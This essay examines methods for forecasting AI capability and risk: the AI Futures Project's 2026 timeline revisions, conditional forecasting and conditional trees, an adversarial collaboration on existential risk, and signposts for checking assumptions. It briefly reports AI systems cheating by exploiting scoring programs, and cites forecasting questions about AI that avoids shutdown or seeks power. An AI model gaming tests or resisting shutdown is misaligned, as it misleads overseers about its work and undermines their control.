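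### Evidence and judgement in the 2026 updates

During 2026 the project's dates moved earlier again. The medians for the automated coder were:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Much of the change in April came from measurements. METR had revised its tests, and the trend was steeper on the revised version. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 then continued the fast trend seen since 2024. But Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened the doubling time partly because they had re-analysed older data, which is a change of interpretation. Lifland's median moved about as much as Kokotajlo's, although the update mentions no cut in Lifland's required horizon. The steeper trend could therefore have produced a revision of this size without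 such a cut.

The August update brought in a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the excess over 1:

time to target = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift's excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the required uplift is 32, as in the median run of the full model, the date is less than four months later.

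The uncertain input is now the present uplift. Staff at Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, which would leave 13 months to go. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, which would leave 44 months. With the new method, the argument is about how useful AI already is instead of what an automated coder requires, which is an improvement because researchers can measure present usefulness.

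The doubling time is less well supported than it looks. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. But 1.25 was the median answer in a survey of heavy users, and 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. Lifland and colleagues adjusted for an unusually capable new model and got about three and a half months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

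A third method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. It then extended this relationship and guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Nobody knows what revenue an automated coder would bring.

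The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement deserves less weight than agreement among three independent measurements, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three used the same model of computing power and research to turn those inputs into dates. The authors said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admitted they might have been biased towards their existing views.

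Halstead, by contrast, thought his model's results were overconfident and lowered the estimated chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

The August update also changed what the dates meant. The forecasters realised they had never settled whether their forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown, and that some of them had been assuming there would be none. They decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. The April and August medians may therefore be answers to slightly different questions.

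In November the main cause was new evidence, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The December remodelling had added years to the forecast largely by assuming that AI would help research less before coding was fully automated, and the new estimate was direct evidence against that assumption.

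The authors then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
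| Keep only the runs of the full model with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method bases the forecast only on runs that show a large enough speed-up by November 2026. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's August inputs, fewer than 400 would qualify. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the forecast date later, because the remaining runs were accelerating less steeply.

Filtering is a sound way to update a model that is basically right. But when so few runs survive, the survivors are those with extreme inputs, and which inputs count as extreme depends on how wide the forecaster happened to make each range. The paper examines several explanations for the model's error, including wrong inputs and wrong equations, but reaches no firm conclusion. If the equations are wrong, the surviving runs still contain the error because they use the same equations.

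The estimate of 1.7 may also be too high. METR gave a wide range for the total speed-up, and anyone who had trusted the August model should have favoured the lower part of that range, because the estimate was surprising under that model. Dates calculated from exactly 1.7 don't account for this.

### Objections to the November forecast

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out. Two weeks later, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected to what the AI Futures Project had built on them.

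His first objection concerns the last step of the model. The project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In the model, this happens fairly soon after AI masters AI research, but many people who forecast later dates think progress in other fields will have to wait for data that AI companies don't have. Evidence that AI research is speeding up doesn't help resolve that disagreement. A reader could accept the project's date for the superhuman AI researcher and still expect top-expert-dominating AI many years later.

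Tadepalli also thinks that computing power for experiments explains much more of the speed-up than the project allows for. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. Progress can also accelerate without much automation, as in 2024, when growth on the Epoch index nearly doubled from about 8 points a year to about 15 while AI coding tools were still weak.

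His strongest argument tests a model's assumption by calculating what else it would imply. He had earlier attributed a speed-up of about 1.6 times to AI by assuming that it made each researcher seven times as fast. If that were true, he calculated, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. He doubted that its researchers would agree. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that such answers imply that researchers are 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

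The comparison is slightly unfair to the project because GPT-5.2 was already useful. The OpenAI figure measures only what newer systems add to it, so the total help researchers get from AI must be greater. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher. But this can't easily explain the gap between 1.3 and 7, and the forecast for 2027 depends on where in that range the true figure lies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who now works at METR and is among those most alarmed by the evidence, agrees with the other camp that the debate urgently needs more and better data.

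## Conditional questions and the sources of disagreement

More data will end an argument about AI only if both sides would draw the same conclusion from it. Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another happens, can show in advance whether they would.

Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that an automated coder will exist by the end of 2030. A facilitator also asks whether the longest 80% time horizon will pass 100 hours by the end of 2028, and how likely the automated coder would be in either case:

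| | Horizon passes 100 hours | Automated coder if it does | Automated coder if it doesn't | Automated coder overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 70% | 10% | 46% |
| Ben | 20% | 70% | 10% | 22% |
| Carla | 60% | 30% | 10% | 22% |

Each overall figure is the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of each answer. For Ana, that is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%.

Ben and Carla give the same forecast for different reasons. Ana and Ben disagree only about the trend, so they will agree by the start of 2029, whether or not the horizon has passed 100 hours by then. Ana and Carla expect the same trend but disagree about what a long horizon would imply for the forecast. If the horizon passes 100 hours, the gap between Ana and Carla will grow from 24 percentage points to 40. They would do better to argue now about what the job requires than to wait for more data on the trend.

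*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the premises of these arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Ana and Ben have a factual dispute, while Ana and Carla have a causal one. Conditional questions work well for telling factual disputes from causal ones, but they don't help with moral disputes, and they work only if everyone has first agreed on the definitions.

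### How much a question can settle

A question is worth asking if its answer would change the forecast and the forecaster doesn't already know the answer. The Brier score offers a way to combine the two. Suppose a forecaster gives event U a 10% chance. She thinks question A has a 20% chance of a "yes", after which she would put U at 30%. After a "no" she would put it at 5%. If her probabilities are right, her expected Brier score on U is:

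- Before she learns the answer: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090
- After a "yes": 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.210
- After a "no": 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

The average score after learning the answer is 0.2 × 0.210 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.080, down from 0.090, so A removes about a ninth of her uncertainty about U.

A question about a more dramatic event can reduce uncertainty less. Suppose a "yes" to question B would raise her probability of U to 80%, but "yes" has only a 0.5% chance. Her expected score falls to about 0.0875, which removes less than 3% of the uncertainty. People who argue about AI often name events like the one in B when asked what would change their minds.

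The Forecasting Research Institute uses logarithms instead of squared errors. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, explain that many of their forecasters gave very low probabilities, and that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The essay *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the institute's formula as computer code. In ordinary notation it is:

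information value = c × D(y) + (1 − c) × D(n)

D(q) = q × log(q ÷ u) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − u))

Here u is the present probability of U, c is the chance of a "yes", and y and n are the probabilities of U after a "yes" and after a "no". D measures how far an answer would move the forecast, and is zero if the forecast would stay at u. The institute then divides the result by the value of a certain answer about U itself, which is −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u). This gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about U that the question would remove on average. For question A the share is 14%, or 11% by the Brier score.

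### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure to test a way of finding good questions. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each node is an event and each link shows how much that event would raise or lower the chance of a final outcome. In their example, learning that someone is vaccinated halves the chance of infection, and then learning that the person has been exposed multiplies it by 3.5.

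They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, one at a time, for about an hour each. A typical interview went like this:

1. The interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000.
2. They named events that would change this estimate substantially. An event had to be at least 10% likely, which ruled out most of the wilder ideas.
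3. They chose one event and gave a new estimate, supposing that it had happened.
4. They looked for a stronger sign of danger at a later date, and then for another one after that.

The interviewers began with fixed dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070. These didn't suit people who expected advanced AI soon, so later interviewees chose their own dates. Each interviewee could earn $1,000 if a question from their interview ranked among the most valuable.

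Few of the events were described precisely enough to forecast. "Major progress in interpretability by 2030", for example, needs a rule for what counts as major. A team of writers turned the interview notes into 75 questions with such rules, and adjusted thresholds where the answer would otherwise have been nearly certain.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers kept 11 questions, based partly on those quick judgements, and later restored two they had dropped. The same eight people then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts also rated three or six questions each.

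For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The best questions from each source, by the average share of uncertainty they would settle, were:

| Question | Source | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from voting, money, travel or the internet | Interviews | 3.55% |
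| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a demanding Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions that close by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. For questions that close later, they were 11 times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

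The comparison is somewhat biased toward the interview questions. The superforecasters who rated them had also helped choose them, while the platform questions qualified mainly by being popular, and a question can be popular with forecasters even if it has little to do with extinction. The averages also depend on very few people. One respondent's strong opinion raised the average for the question about cutting people off from voting and money, and for every question, at least one respondent would learn little or nothing from the answer.

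The first screening was also unreliable. The researchers dropped two questions and later restored them, and one of these, about large-scale deaths, ended up ranked first. Others who use the method and want to save time should probably shorten a step other than screening. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each.

A tree with several nodes also needs forecasts for combinations of events, because two alarming events may be more than twice as alarming as one, or the second may add no new information. The superforecasters therefore judged all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no" answers to four leading questions. Ten questions would have 1,024 combinations, so anyone who builds a large tree has to assume that most of its branches don't interact.

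### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 who were seriously concerned. Nine people in the first group were superforecasters, and the second group was mostly AI safety researchers. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

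Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They debated on a forum, read each other's reasons, and took part in about 35 moderated one-hour calls, in which each person summarised the other's view. The median estimates hardly converged:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the public and political reaction to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4.

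Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They may overrate these summaries a little. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right.

The participants and the researchers came up with roughly 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast or narrow the disagreement. Everyone made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them. The researchers chose four for longer forecasts of about an hour each. For the median member of each group, the questions would settle these shares of the uncertainty:

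| Question, closing by 2030 unless stated | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth passes 15% in a year (by 2070) | 8.93% | 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Major powers declare war | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 0.43% | 1.15% |
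| Lethal technologies advance | 0.00% | 0.45% |

The question about METR's findings would have brought the groups closest together. The median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, but would then have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%. Concerned participants would have worried less after a "no", since AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. Even so, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would have narrowed the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

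Both groups put a lot of weight on whether people they trusted would change their minds. This is reasonable, because those people would presumably have good grounds for doing so. But it doesn't much help anyone looking for the evidence itself, and if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, none of them will respond to new facts.

The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. The groups disagreed greatly about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

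Other adversarial collaborations also seldom end in agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said beliefs had not shifted, and about 41% said it was complicated.

### What carries over to capability forecasts

Because the project asked about catastrophe, its ranking of questions doesn't transfer to forecasts of capability. For the median member of each group, learning whether AI would write academic articles and popular apps on its own by 2030 would not have reduced uncertainty about extinction. The same information could greatly reduce uncertainty about when AI will do an engineer's job.

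The groups disagreed less about AI's capabilities than about its risks. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics also thought a "yes" to the coding question by 2030 was slightly more likely (70% against 65%), and a "yes" to the question about solving new mathematical problems twice as likely (20% against 10%). The groups did disagree about robots and about AI that writes AI, but a person's estimate of the danger is a poor guide to what they expect AI to be able to do.

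Single questions should also settle more uncertainty in capability forecasting than in forecasting catastrophe. A person who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Someone who gives even odds to an automated coder by 2030 can consistently expect much larger changes in her forecast. Suppose she thinks a question about the 2028 time horizon is equally likely to come out either way, and she would move to 80% on one answer and 20% on the other. That question would settle 28% of her uncertainty on the institute's measure. For most participants in the adversarial collaboration, even their own best crux would have settled much less.

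### Three disputes about capability

Sarma and colleagues set out three disputes about AI capability in their RAND report: whether scaling is enough, how fast use will spread, and how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level. Forecasters can isolate each dispute with a well-chosen conditional question.

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. The best argument that scaling is enough is that models built on much the same principles have kept improving for years, in many subjects at once, including some that critics had declared out of reach. The counterargument is that companies can scale up only what they know how to train and measure. If a job depends on learning from months of experience with the same colleagues and code, for example, a model could keep improving on tests without ever becoming able to do it. A facilitator could ask, "If training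 runs in 2029 use 100 times today's computing power, and nobody finds a fundamentally new method, how likely is an automated coder by 2030?" Two people who both answer 80% agree about scaling. If their overall forecasts still differ, they may disagree about whether anyone will pay for the chips.

People who expect use to spread quickly point out that companies can start using software the day it comes out, that competition pushes them to adopt it, and that a sufficiently capable system could do much of its own integration into a business. The best reply is that firms gain little from a general-purpose technology until they reorganise around it, as factories did with electricity. Where mistakes are serious, someone also has to be accountable for what the system does. A conditional question about this disagreement should assume that the capability exists: "If a system that can do an engineer's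 whole job goes on sale in 2028, what share of software firms will have given it the job by 2030?" The computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and the economist who expects little effect on labour until 2045 might both say 10%.

The dispute about progress beyond human level is harder to test because human-level AI doesn't exist yet. The case for rapid gains is that human ability isn't a natural limit. Chess programs kept improving after they beat the world champion, and a company with an AI as good as its best human researcher could run thousands of copies of it. The case for slower gains is that the copies would still have to wait for experiments, that the remaining problems get harder, and that in fields such as medicine the evidence comes from trials that take years. It is useful to ask forecasters about the interval, with a question such as "If an automated coder arrives in 2029,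 how long will it be before AI matches top experts at virtually everything?" Much of Tadepalli's disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about intervals of this kind, so comparing their dates for the automated coder wouldn't reveal it.

### Answers that don't fit together

People often answer conditional questions inconsistently. Someone who gives U a 10% chance, a crux a 20% chance, and U a 60% chance if the crux happens has implied a 12% chance (20% × 60%) that both happen, which is more than the 10% she gave U alone. McCaslin and colleagues automatically detected such answers in their survey and asked people to revise them.

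Smaller inconsistencies can be useful to the forecaster. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes someone who starts with a forecast of 10%, thinks through a related event, and finds that their conditional forecasts imply 13%. The exercise clarifies the person's view, and the essay treats the change as a sign that the question was informative.

But the change can also make an uninformative question look useful. Suppose the forecaster would be at 13% whether the answer was "yes" or "no". The formula compares 13% with the original 10%, so the question appears to settle 1.4% of the uncertainty even though its answer makes no difference. That score would be higher than those of nearly all the 2030 questions for the median concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for the probability after a "yes" and calculating the probability after a "no".

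Group medians can look incoherent even when every individual is consistent. On a question about evidence of misalignment, the concerned group's median risk was 20% if the answer was "yes" and 12% if it was "no", but its initial overall median was 25%. No single person could consistently hold all three views, because the overall risk must lie between the two conditional risks. The medians come from different people, so studying how beliefs fit together requires the individual answers.

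### Correlation mistaken for cause

A conditional forecast describes what a forecaster would believe on learning that something had happened. That can differ greatly from what would follow if somebody made it happen.

The experts who rated the question about AI systems cutting people off from voting and money judged extinction, on average, more than twice as likely if this happened as if it didn't. A reader, Will Aldred, asked why they didn't expect such a warning to frighten governments into action and so reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each question, and that those experts may have thought this kind of event wouldn't provoke a strong reaction.

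In the adversarial collaboration, one question was about two AI disasters, the second worse than the first. Whether the disasters raised or lowered the concerned group's median estimate of the risk depended on the version of the question. In the ten-minute version, the estimate was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. In the longer version, with more precise rules and about an hour to think, it was 17% if they happened and again 23% if they didn't. Disasters are evidence that AI is dangerous, but they may also lead people to control it, and the participants seem to have weighed these two effects differently each time.

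The same confusion could mislead an official who uses capability forecasts. Suppose she asks how likely an automated coder is by 2030 if the government limits large training runs in 2027. A forecaster might raise the probability, reasoning that a government would do this only if AI were advancing alarmingly fast. The official could then conclude that limits speed up AI progress. To learn the policy's effect, she should ask about two worlds that are identical until a vote on the limit, which narrowly passes in one and narrowly fails in the other.

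### Disagreement about which questions matter

The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, and the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technology and visible harm. Funding research on one group's questions might therefore do little to persuade the other. Sponsors have to decide whose uncertainty they want to reduce, and a list of "key uncertainties" that only one group wrote will probably not interest the other.

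The essay on conditional forecasting suggests that people may also use different categories to think about the world. One forecaster might think in terms of "institutional competence" and so treat two questions about how governments handle different crises as the same question, while another might consider the two crises unrelated. If both fill in a tree that someone else designed, this difference won't be visible in their probabilities. The essay proposes that each forecaster build a tree and then assign probabilities to the other's.

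### Conditional forecasts by AI systems

AI systems could reduce the cost of trees, their main drawback, by doing some of the work. The essay reports a test of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned to write cruxes, at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the room wrote cruxes for long-range questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged these cruxes and the model's without knowing which were which. Based on the judges' forecasts, the model's cruxes were more informative on average than the human ones. The test was very small, and the people writing cruxes were working quickly.

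AI seems to be worse at answering conditional questions than at writing them. AI forecasters have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, though systems from late 2026 may have narrowed the gap. One likely reason for the gap is that a system can often find a published estimate of how likely an event is, but seldom one of how likely it is if another event happens.

Testing this by waiting for outcomes is slow, and a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) instead checks a system's answers against each other. If a system gives event A a 40% chance and B a 50% chance given A, it should give a 20% chance to both happening. If it says 30%, a trader could make a guaranteed profit by betting against its answers, and the size of that profit measures the inconsistency.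 In the paper's tests, systems with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores on questions that had resolved. A system can still be perfectly consistent and wrong, for instance if it answers every conditional question as though the condition made no difference.

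## Checking assumptions before the forecast date

Some of the assumptions behind a forecast about 2030 imply something about next year, so people can check them years before the forecast's outcome is known. Military planners have a method for choosing which assumptions to watch.

### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. RAND's summary of Dewar's 2002 book blames many unwelcome surprises on assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, starts from an existing plan and goes through five steps:

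1. List the plan's assumptions, including the unwritten ones.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the planning period.
3. Name signposts, which are observable events or measurements that would show an assumption holding or failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption less likely to fail.
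5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

The second step requires only that an event be plausible, so planners who disagree about its probability can still agree to watch for it.

Suppose a labour ministry trusts the date of autumn 2029 for the automated coder, which follows from Kokotajlo's April 2026 inputs of a 4-month doubling time and a required horizon of one work-year. The ministry therefore plans to open a retraining scheme for programmers in mid-2029. Four of the plan's assumptions come from the forecast:

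| Assumption | If it fails | What could break it | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doubling time stays at 4 months | 7 months moves the date to 2032, and 3 months to late 2028 | A chip shortage, or AI that speeds up AI research | The longest 80% horizon in April 2027 |
| A one-year horizon is enough | Ten work-years moves the date to late 2030 | Systems pass very long tests but still need engineers beside them | Companies with the best systems keep hiring programmers |
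| Tests represent real work | The scheme may open years too early | Employers' tasks prove harder than test tasks | Success rates on real tasks inside companies |
| Nobody slows development | The scheme opens too early | A law or an agreed pause | A binding limit on training runs |

The plan, unlike the forecast, also assumes that programmers will keep their jobs until AI can replace all of them. But firms could stop hiring beginners years earlier. A ministry that examined only the forecast would miss this assumption.

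The ministry can't control the doubling time, but it could persuade large software firms to give six months' notice of layoffs. This shaping action would make the scheme more likely to open in time. As a hedge, the ministry could write the scheme's rules and train a small staff in 2027, then open the scheme within months if the date moved earlier.

### How far a signpost should move a belief

A signpost helps only if the competing assumptions imply different readings. If the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours, a doubling time of 4 months would take it to 12 hours in a year (3 doublings), while a doubling time of 7 months would take it to about 5 hours (1.71 doublings).

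Suppose the measurement has a typical error of 0.7 doublings, and the errors follow a bell curve. An observation of x doublings then favours the faster assumption over the slower one by this ratio:

ratio = exp(((x − 1.71)² − (x − 3)²) ÷ (2 × 0.7²))

If the ministry observes 3 doublings, the ratio is a little over 5 to 1. An official who gave the two assumptions equal chances should now give the faster one about 84%. A sceptic who gave it 20% should move to about 57%. They still disagree, but slightly less. An observation of 2.4 doublings is about halfway between the predictions and should hardly change either person's estimate.

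A longer wait makes it easier to tell the two assumptions apart. If progress exactly matches the faster assumption, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1 after six months but passes 800 to 1 after two years. Nobody should take the second figure literally, because the calculation allows only two possibilities, each with a constant doubling time. If the doubling time changed halfway through, both assumptions would be wrong. Waiting two years would also use up more than half of the ministry's preparation time.

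### When the measure fails first

The ministry's chosen signpost may not distinguish the two assumptions in April 2027 unless METR adds longer tasks. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks, and the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon. An 80% horizon of 5 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of 20 to 30 hours, and an 80% horizon of 12 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of 48 to 72 hours. Both assumptions therefore predict results beyond the range that METR can measure well.

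Scores also jump when a new system comes out. After the 1.5-hour reading of April 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. That one system added 1.4 doublings, nearly the whole year's growth under the slower assumption. A forecaster who set the signpost for one day in April could get a very different result in May.

Benchmarks can become useless even faster. The best system solved about 5% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems when Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025. About 14 months later, Epoch declared it saturated, meaning the best scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. Anyone who had chosen a Tier 4 score as a signpost for 2027 would need a different signpost.

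AI systems sometimes cheat, getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. One model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted such attempts. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is 18 months of progress even at 4 months per doubling. Forecasters who use time horizons as a signpost should say in advance how they will count cheating.

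### Whether test horizons carry over to real work

Data from inside AI companies now offer a way to check the ministry's third assumption. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July showing how often its AI completed research tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google published a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its own series in November. Naam uses these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue against the popular charts of AI progress.

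On Naam's reading, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. He compares both figures with the time horizons implied by the systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The implied horizons are roughly 6 hours for Google, 41 times his figure, and 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure.

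Part of this gap arises because METR measures its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while someone who knows the particular field could be up to ten times faster. Even if the full tenfold difference applied here, a three- or fourfold gap would remain.

At 4 months per doubling, a constant 33-fold gap would delay the automated coder from autumn 2029 to mid-2031. A growing gap would delay it further, and Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the original *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

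Four months is a short test, because it allows only one doubling under the 4-month assumption and about half a doubling under the 7-month assumption. If the company figures were as noisy as in the ministry's example, even no growth would favour the slower assumption by only 2 to 1. The company figures may be less noisy, since companies can measure many more tasks than METR, but a longer series would be much more convincing.

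Researchers at OpenAI also choose which tasks to give to AI. As the systems improve, the researchers may hand over harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. But they probably don't give AI the tasks they expect it to fail, so the horizon across all their work could be even shorter than 16 minutes. OpenAI could separate these effects by saving a sample of real tasks and giving the same sample to each new system.

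Other evidence supports Naam's doubts about tests. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures had accelerated, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

The best evidence that the trend applies to other work comes from a METR study of nine benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving. METR's *Featured Research* reports rates of improvement generally similar to the original seven-month doubling. This shows the trend isn't limited to software, but benchmarks can't show how AI does on work they leave out. Naam makes a good case that a nine-hour horizon on tests doesn't mean a company can hand nine-hour tasks to AI. His evidence that progress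 on real work is too slow to meet the forecasts is weaker.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic tested the assumption about mechanism more directly than any earlier work. Four METR researchers worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They received test scores for unreleased models, training data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They did not ask to try the models themselves.

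*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR estimated the pace of model improvement. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to give each model a single score. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that unreleased models could go on the same timeline. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with the system card for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

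The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its other assumptions. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The pace before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. METR therefore relied on judgement and on evidence it couldn't publish when it concluded, with wide uncertainty, that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and its team was not unanimous.

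The cause of the increase was harder to work out. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but other causes were possible, including more computing power for experiments and more staff. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026.

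Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. OpenAI's data also fit a more modest account. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own pace on a metric similar to METR's, although many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

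Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what METR's estimate would mean if AI were the main cause. Better software is only one source of progress, alongside training compute, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. She assumes that researchers' labour and experimental computing power matter equally:

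rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute follows its previous trend, doubling or tripling the rate of progress requires four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra estimates that about ten times today's labour would be needed. She pictures this as every researcher experiencing ten days for each calendar day.

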